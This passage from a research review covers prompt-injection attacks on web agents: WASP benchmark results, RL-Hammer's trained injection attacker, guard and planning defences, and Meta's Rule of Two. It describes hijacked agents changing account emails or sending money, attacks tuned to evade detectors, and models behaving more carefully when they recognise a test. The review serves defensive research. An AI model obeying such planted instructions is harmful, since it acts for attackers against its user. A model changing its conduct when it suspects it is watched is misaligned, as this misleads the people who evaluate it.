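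A hijacked agent often completed the user's task as well, so a user who checked only for the thumbs-up would have seen nothing wrong. In its worst configuration, o1 completed the user's task in 59 of the 84 tests and started to follow the attacker in 72, so it must have done both in at least 47.

Links generally hijacked agents more often than plain text did. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, links succeeded in 36 of 42 tests and plain text in 13. The team's explanation is that an agent can more easily disregard the attacker's demand when it appears openly in plain text than when the agent sees it only after clicking a link.

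All these injections mentioned the user's actual task. This assumption favors the attacker, but it isn't far-fetched, since someone who plants a comment on a GitLab issue can guess that some visitors will want to reply. The team also tried generic wording on two agents that had the warning in their system prompts. Hijackings fell from 19 to 6 for GPT-4o with screenshots and from 42 to 27 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Completed attacks stayed at one for GPT-4o and fell from three to none for Claude. Knowing the user's task therefore helps the attacker a great deal, but an attacker who doesn't know it can still divert Claude about a third of the time.

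### A warning and a ranking of instructions

The warning told the model that a malicious party might try to hijack it through instructions in the web page's content, and that it should disregard them. This cut hijackings roughly in half for GPT-4o but made little difference for GPT-4o-mini or Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every agent completed slightly more of its users' tasks with the warning than without it.

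The warning may have worked better because it told the model to look out for a particular keyword that attackers might use, and the link injections used that keyword. An attacker who chose different words might have succeeded more often.

In instruction hierarchy, a more ambitious defence, developers train the model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's and the user's instructions override anything in a tool's output. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini and o1 this way. To give the defence a fair chance, Evtimov and colleagues built the tool-calling scaffolding so that web content reached the model only as tool output, the lowest rank. In principle, the model should then always have followed the user's request over a stranger's comment.

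The injections nevertheless hijacked both models in more than half of the tests. For o1, the number of hijackings also depended on where the team put the general instructions for operating the browser. There were 72 when the instructions were in a "system" message and 49 when the same text was in a "developer" message. The team found this puzzling, because system messages are supposed to rank higher and the user's request was in a separate user message both times.

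These results show that the training did not stop the attacks, but not how much it helped, because the team had no version of o1 without it for comparison. The team also tried o1 in VisualWebArena's scaffolding but left those runs out because the model failed to write its actions in the required format. GPT-4o-mini ran in both scaffoldings and was hijacked 45 times with instruction hierarchy in use, compared with 29 times without it. But the switch also gave the model a memory of earlier pages and a different way of issuing actions, and its completed user tasks dropped from 63 to 25, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence.

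### Security by incompetence

Most of the hijackings did not achieve the attacker's goal. GPT-4o with screenshots and no warning started to follow the attacker's instructions in 36 tests and achieved the attacker's goal in three. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence" because the agents are easy to hijack but too unskilled to complete the attack. They suggest that realistic attacks usually take several steps, and that an agent has to complete every step without making a mistake or returning to the user's task.

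To see where the attacks failed, the team manually reviewed GPT-4o's actions for all 21 attacker goals. In nearly half of the runs, the agent's first action after reading the injection served the attacker. In some of those runs, the agent later returned to the user's task. In others, it clicked on irrelevant things while its written reasoning was still about the attacker's goal. These runs are the best evidence that some attacks failed because the agent was incompetent.

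Successful attacks could be quick. In one run, the user asked GPT-4o to upvote a forum post. The agent clicked the planted link, landed on the account settings page, typed in the attacker's email address and saved the change. It then stopped without upvoting anything.

One failed run is harder to interpret. The user wanted a comment on a GitLab issue, and the attacker wanted the user's profile made public. The agent went to the profile page as the attacker instructed, then returned to the user's request without changing the setting. It no longer had the issue's address, so it searched through projects for something to comment on, and neither goal was achieved. The team presents this as a partial success for the attacker, but one would also expect even a capable model to have this trouble when its scaffolding shows it only the current page.

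The results for the two injection formats suggest that memory mattered a lot. In VisualWebArena's scaffolding, GPT-4o with screenshots and GPT-4o-mini completed attacks only from links, which carry the instructions to the next page, and never from plain text. The tool-calling scaffolding does keep a short memory, and there 10 of o1's 14 completed attacks (in its worst configuration) came from plain text. Counting only links, o1 completed four attacks and GPT-4o with screenshots completed three. Most of o1's apparent lead in competence therefore comes from plain-text tests, which GPT-4o's scaffolding made nearly impossible to complete.

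Links hijacked Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 34 of 42 tests, but it completed none of those attacks. The team suspects a different handicap here, that the screenshots cut off part of the address and so may have hidden the attacker's instructions. If so, a more capable model would have failed too.

The fairest comparison of skill is between models in the same scaffolding. GPT-4o-mini and o1 both ran in the tool-calling loop, where GPT-4o-mini completed none of the attacks after 45 hijackings and o1 completed 14 after 72. That supports the team's reading. The other pairs add little. In VisualWebArena's text scaffolding, GPT-4o completed one attack and the weaker GPT-4o-mini completed two, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

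The agents' scores on ordinary work also don't correspond to how many attacks they completed. The team ran several of the agents, without injections, on tasks from WebArena, VisualWebArena's predecessor. These tasks are much harder than WASP's thumbs-ups and comments. Text-only GPT-4o completed 19% of them and o1 completed 21%, yet GPT-4o completed one attack and o1 completed 14. Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed only 2% of the tasks, partly because it spent so many actions opening the browser and logging in, but it completed five attacks.

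The agents' incompetence is probably part of the explanation, but the experiment did not isolate it. Doing so would require testing the same models in the same scaffolding with and without the memory. The team's warning holds either way. They expected hijackings to do more harm as agents improved unless developers added proper protection, and a longer memory is one of the first improvements a developer would make.

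### Limits of the benchmark

WASP covers only two websites. Evtimov and colleagues wanted to add others, such as encyclopedias and travel-booking sites, as well as tests for agents that write code or operate a whole desktop. They also acknowledged that WASP's injections had too little variety. Because the code is public, other researchers can write new injections and run them on the same 42 scenarios. A full run takes about four to six hours.

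The lack of variety became a bigger problem as models improved. *ceLLMate* (2025), which proposes a way to restrict what browser agents can do, described WASP as the only open-source benchmark of its kind but criticised its small set of goals and user tasks. It also argued that fixed attacks no longer test defences very well, because developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection. A low score on WASP might therefore mean only that a model can resist these particular injections. It might also mean that the model recognised the test, since Li, Chew and colleagues found in *WARP* that models often identify runs from WASP and similar benchmarks as evaluations.

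Evtimov and colleagues concluded that existing defences were inadequate even against simple, hand-written injections. They did not present these injections as the strongest possible attacks, and they challenged other researchers to develop stronger ones and measure them with WASP.

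## Stronger attacks and newer defences since WASP

In WASP, Evtimov and colleagues showed that web agents were easy to divert with hand-written injections, but not what a more determined attacker could achieve. Six months later, in October 2025, Evtimov and three of those colleagues helped produce a stronger attack. In 2026, Evtimov co-authored Dziemian and colleagues' paper on indirect prompt injection.

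### Training a model to write injections

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to attack others. Their method, RL-Hammer, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The attacking model, a small version of Llama, receives a goal such as unlocking the user's front door and writes an injection for it. The team puts the injection in the output of a tool the target model is using, and rewards the attacking model if the target issues the attacker's command with the right details. The attack is black-box, meaning it relies only on the target's responses.

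*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a later paper on defences, gives an example of the effect of RL-Hammer's training. A user asks an agent to open a recipe for blueberry scones, and the page contains a request to transfer $500 from the user's Venmo account. A small Llama model ignores the original request. After 20 rounds of training, RL-Hammer rewrites the request in a way that gets the same model to send the money.

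The main experiment used InjecAgent, where the agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one that the attacker wants it to use. Wen and colleagues call this a kind of worst case. The table shows how often the target issued the attacker's command in 100 cases held out from training.

| Target model | Best of the benchmark's fixed injections | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 100% |
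| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with instruction hierarchy, the defence that also failed to protect o1 in WASP. Meta had trained the SecAlign model specifically to ignore injected instructions, and two of its developers, Zharmagambetov and Guo, were on the team that broke it. A near-zero score against fixed injections was a poor guide to how either defence would do against an attacker who could practise.

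These are single commands in a simulated setting, though, and the team did not run RL-Hammer on WASP. On AgentDojo, where the agent can use all the tools in its environment, the attack's success rate fell to 51% for GPT-4o and 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the team gave the agents the attackers' goals directly, as if the user had asked for them, GPT-4o achieved only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. Incompetence therefore still protected users to some extent, but RL-Hammer's success rate against GPT-4o was about four-fifths of the rate the model reached when given the goals directly.

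The attacks transferred unevenly between models. Injections trained on GPT-4o worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash 56% of the time, but on GPT-5 only 1% of the time. An attacker therefore usually needs many attempts against the specific model they want to hijack, which costs money and might get them banned by the provider. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is the method's main limitation. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports a method that performs competitively with far fewer queries and less access to the target's environment.

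Two programs built to spot prompt injection caught fewer than 20% of RL-Hammer's attacks, while GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the text, caught 85%. After the team also rewarded attacks for evading detection, none of the four detectors they tried caught any, and the attacks still succeeded 97% of the time. But the comparison figures match those for the undefended Llama model, so this experiment probably doesn't show that one injection can fool both a detector and a hardened model.

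Wen and colleagues concluded that the defences were fragile and that existing benchmarks may underestimate the risk. But when *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) re-tested published injection techniques as hand-written templates, none of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In *Heads of Security* (2026), however, an RL-Hammer attacker trained against the newer GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 36% to 40% of cases, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Developers seem to have defended fairly well against published techniques, but only partly against attackers who adapt.

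### Models that recognise a test

Low scores may also arise because models recognise that they are being tested. Li and colleagues tested six frontier models in 4,608 runs on WASP, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and DoomArena, another test of attacks on agents. When asked what each run was for, the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. On three of the four benchmarks, models also remarked that they were being evaluated without being asked.

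To see whether this changes behaviour, the team told the models explicitly that the run was an evaluation. On DoomArena, this cue lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while an unrelated cue of the same length did not lower it. The result is good evidence that suspicion makes models more careful. The figure can't be used to correct WASP's results, because the team measured it on a different benchmark. It may also understate the difference between a test and real use, since many of the models already suspected a test before they saw the cue.

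The team then built a benchmark, WARP, with 50 tasks designed to be harder and more realistic. Attacks succeeded in 80.7% of WARP runs, compared with 27.0% on WASP and 22.3% on DoomArena with the same six models. WARP also adapts its attacks, so the gap reflects both stronger injections and less recognisable tests, and the injections could account for most of it.

The abstract does not specify whether 27.0% is WASP's intermediate or end-to-end rate. If it is the intermediate rate, which measures hijacking, it is near the low end of the 2025 results, which ran from 17% to 86%. If it is the end-to-end rate, which measures completed attacks, it is higher than any agent's score in 2025, and the danger Evtimov and colleagues predicted has arrived.

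Other researchers have changed what they measure. *PIArena* (2026) reuses WASP's 84 cases but shows the model only the page with the injection and scores its response to that page, so its results cover only the start of an attack. *Harness Matters* (2026) addresses security by incompetence with a check that WASP lacks. When an attack fails, the researchers test whether the agent can perform the same kind of action in a harmless task, and they credit it with resisting the attack only if it can.

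### A guard that inspects the page

One way to protect an agent is to have a second model look for injections. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that reads the user's request, a screenshot and the page's HTML, and decides whether the page contains an attack. It runs in parallel with the agent, so the agent doesn't have to wait at each step.

They trained it on about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless. Some came from real websites to which the team had added pop-ups, banners and hidden text. Others came from imitation email, shopping and social media sites, where the attacks appeared in ordinary posts and messages. The harmless examples matter because a guard that flags every page containing instructions would block tutorials and support pages.

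A guard reads the attacker's text too, so an attacker can tell it to ignore the suspicious part. The team therefore trained WARD on 10,500 such attacks. In a final stage, another model repeatedly rewrote its attacks to get past WARD, and the team retrained WARD on the ones that succeeded. This applies much the same idea as RL-Hammer to defence.

Cao and colleagues report nearly perfect detection on benchmarks outside the training data and few false alarms. Their WASP scores measure recall, the share of injections that a guard flags, and not attack success rates or how many of the user's tasks an agent would complete with the guard switched on. High recall on WASP is not very impressive in itself, because GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and even the small Gemma 3 4B flagged every injection without special training as guards. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller detector, flagged none.

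An outside test, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), covered WARD, the warning prompt from WASP and a range of other defences. It assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and can revise a pop-up as many as ten times in response to the defence's feedback. The pop-up looks like an ordinary sign-in notice or security check, and its harmful destination appears only in the page's HTML. The share of attacks completed averaged about 92%, both for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links.

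That average does not show how well WARD did. The agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and WASP's attacker could not create pop-ups. Still, the result agrees with *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which found that a carefully written warning can block a fixed set of attacks but that people and automated attackers easily get around it.

### Planning before reading

A guard can only stop attacks it recognises. Another approach is to design the agent so that an unrecognised attack can do little harm. An ordinary web agent reads the latest page before choosing each action, so a stranger's comment on that page can influence what it does next.

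In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate planning from execution in an agent called Baya. A model reads the user's request and a description of what the website can do, then writes a complete program for the task before it sees any of the site's content. A separate process runs the program on the live site.

Suppose the user wants the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200. The program fetches the products, sorts them and puts one in the cart. If a review contains an instruction to change the account's email address, the program treats it as text and has no step that would carry it out. Text from strangers can supply values or determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step.

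To keep this separation when a program fails, the system lets the model rewrite it up to three times but shows the model only the old code and a restricted error message, with no text from the site. Some tasks, such as summarising reviews, require a model to read strangers' writing. For these, the program can call a model that has no tools and can only return a value. Chow and colleagues found such a call in 11 of the 627 programs they examined.

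None of the injections in WASP's 84 tests diverted Baya with any of the three models tested. This is expected because WASP's attacker always wants something the user did not ask for, and Baya's design rules that out. The design does not prevent a dishonest seller from tricking the agent into buying a counterfeit, because buying something was already part of the plan. Baya also cannot handle a request such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says", where the steps depend on what the agent reads.

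Baya's effect on task completion varies. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 61.1% of the user's tasks on WASP's forum, compared with 100% for an ordinary browser agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it completed 50% on GitLab, compared with 92%. On a more varied set of 581 tasks without attacks, Baya averaged 77.8% and the browser agent 55.1%, perhaps because writing a program from well-described functions is easier than finding the right buttons. Each task took Baya about five and a half minutes and cost $0.70, compared with one minute and $0.16 for the browser agent. Someone also has to prepare each website's description by hand and keep it up to date.

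*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoids that preparation by limiting what an ordinary agent can see and click. A model checks whether the user's task requires each button or link. Its input is only the task, the button or link, and the chain of page elements that enclose it. If the user is ordering a bow tie, Prismata disables the password settings, and a malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence that decision because the review isn't in the chain.

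Villa and colleagues sampled more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content on over 1,500 popular websites and found 1.2% of them in such a chain. Prismata therefore also reads each chain from the top and stops at any sign that text from strangers follows, such as the heading "Reviews". This leaves about 0.1% of cases exposed.

In the main tests, Prismata reduced attack success from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without an attack, the agent's task completion fell slightly, from 29.9% to 26.6%. Under attack it rose from 4.5% to 23.0%, because the agent was no longer being diverted from its task. Prismata also blocked the attacks that had succeeded with WASP's plain goals. The agent was weak to begin with, so these figures don't show how much the restrictions would hinder a more capable one.

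### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a company post with no named authors, gives developers a simpler rule: until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities in one session. These are processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

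One of Meta's examples is a web research assistant. It has to read whatever it finds, fill in forms and send requests to arbitrary addresses. The developer therefore removes its access to private data by running the browser in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts. An injection may still spoil the research, but it can't make the agent read the user's email.

WASP's agents have all three properties. They read strangers' comments, are logged in as the user, and can post and change settings. None of these seems easy to remove, since replying to a GitLab issue requires reading it and having an account. Under the rule, a person would have to approve the agent's actions.

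That is the rule's weak point, as Meta partly concedes. Users may approve warnings without reading them, and approval is impractical for an agent that works in the background. The rule also counts both giving a comment a thumbs-up and deleting a project as changing something, so a developer who follows it literally will either interrupt the user constantly or decide case by case which actions matter. An agent without private data can still do harm, such as by posting spam, which Meta leaves outside the rule's scope.

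Meta's own product shows how strong the pressure is to give an agent all three properties. In September 2026 the company launched Muse, a personal agent that can work unattended with a user's email and calendar. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated part of its computer, has no access to real passwords or keys, and reaches the outside world only through a separate program that it cannot override. Evtimov and colleagues similarly advised engineers in 2020 to put defences around a model instead of relying on the model alone. Meta evidently doesn't consider the problem solved, since it offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

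### WASP results for 2026 agents

Chow and colleagues also ran WASP on two ordinary agents with three 2026 models and published end-to-end rates. One agent used only a browser. The other could also call the website's functions directly and had the same descriptions of them as Baya. There were 48 tests on GitLab and 36 on the forum.

| Model | Agent | Hijacked, GitLab | Hijacked, forum | Attack completed, GitLab | Attack completed, forum |
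|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | browser | 0% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | browser and functions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | browser | 4.2% | 27.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | browser and functions | 6.2% | 52.8% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | browser | 46.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | browser and functions | 2.1% | 36.1% | 0% | 5.6% |

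The paper's abstract gives attack success rates of 25.5% for the browser agent and 16.2% for the other agent, but these are averages of the hijacking rates. Only two attacks in the table reached the attacker's goal, both on the forum with DeepSeek. Li and colleagues' 27.0% is close to the browser agent's average, so it is probably a hijacking rate too, although they tested a different set of models.

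On WASP's own injections, then, better agents have not completed more attacks. In 2025, o1 completed 14 of 84 attacks. Incompetence does not explain the newer result well, at least for Claude, which completed all the user's tasks with the browser. In a quarter of the forum tests it took a step towards the attacker's goal, but it never completed that goal and still finished the user's task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also flagged all of WASP's injections when Cao and colleagues used it as a guard. It sometimes follows these attacks for a step or two while doing another task, even though it can evidently recognise them when that is its only job.

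Chow and colleagues did not examine whether the models abandoned the attacks because they recognised them, suspected they were being tested, or lost track of the instructions. They also used WASP's original attack templates, so the zeros show how 2026 agents handle text that a person wrote in 2025, not how they would handle an attacker who adapts to them.
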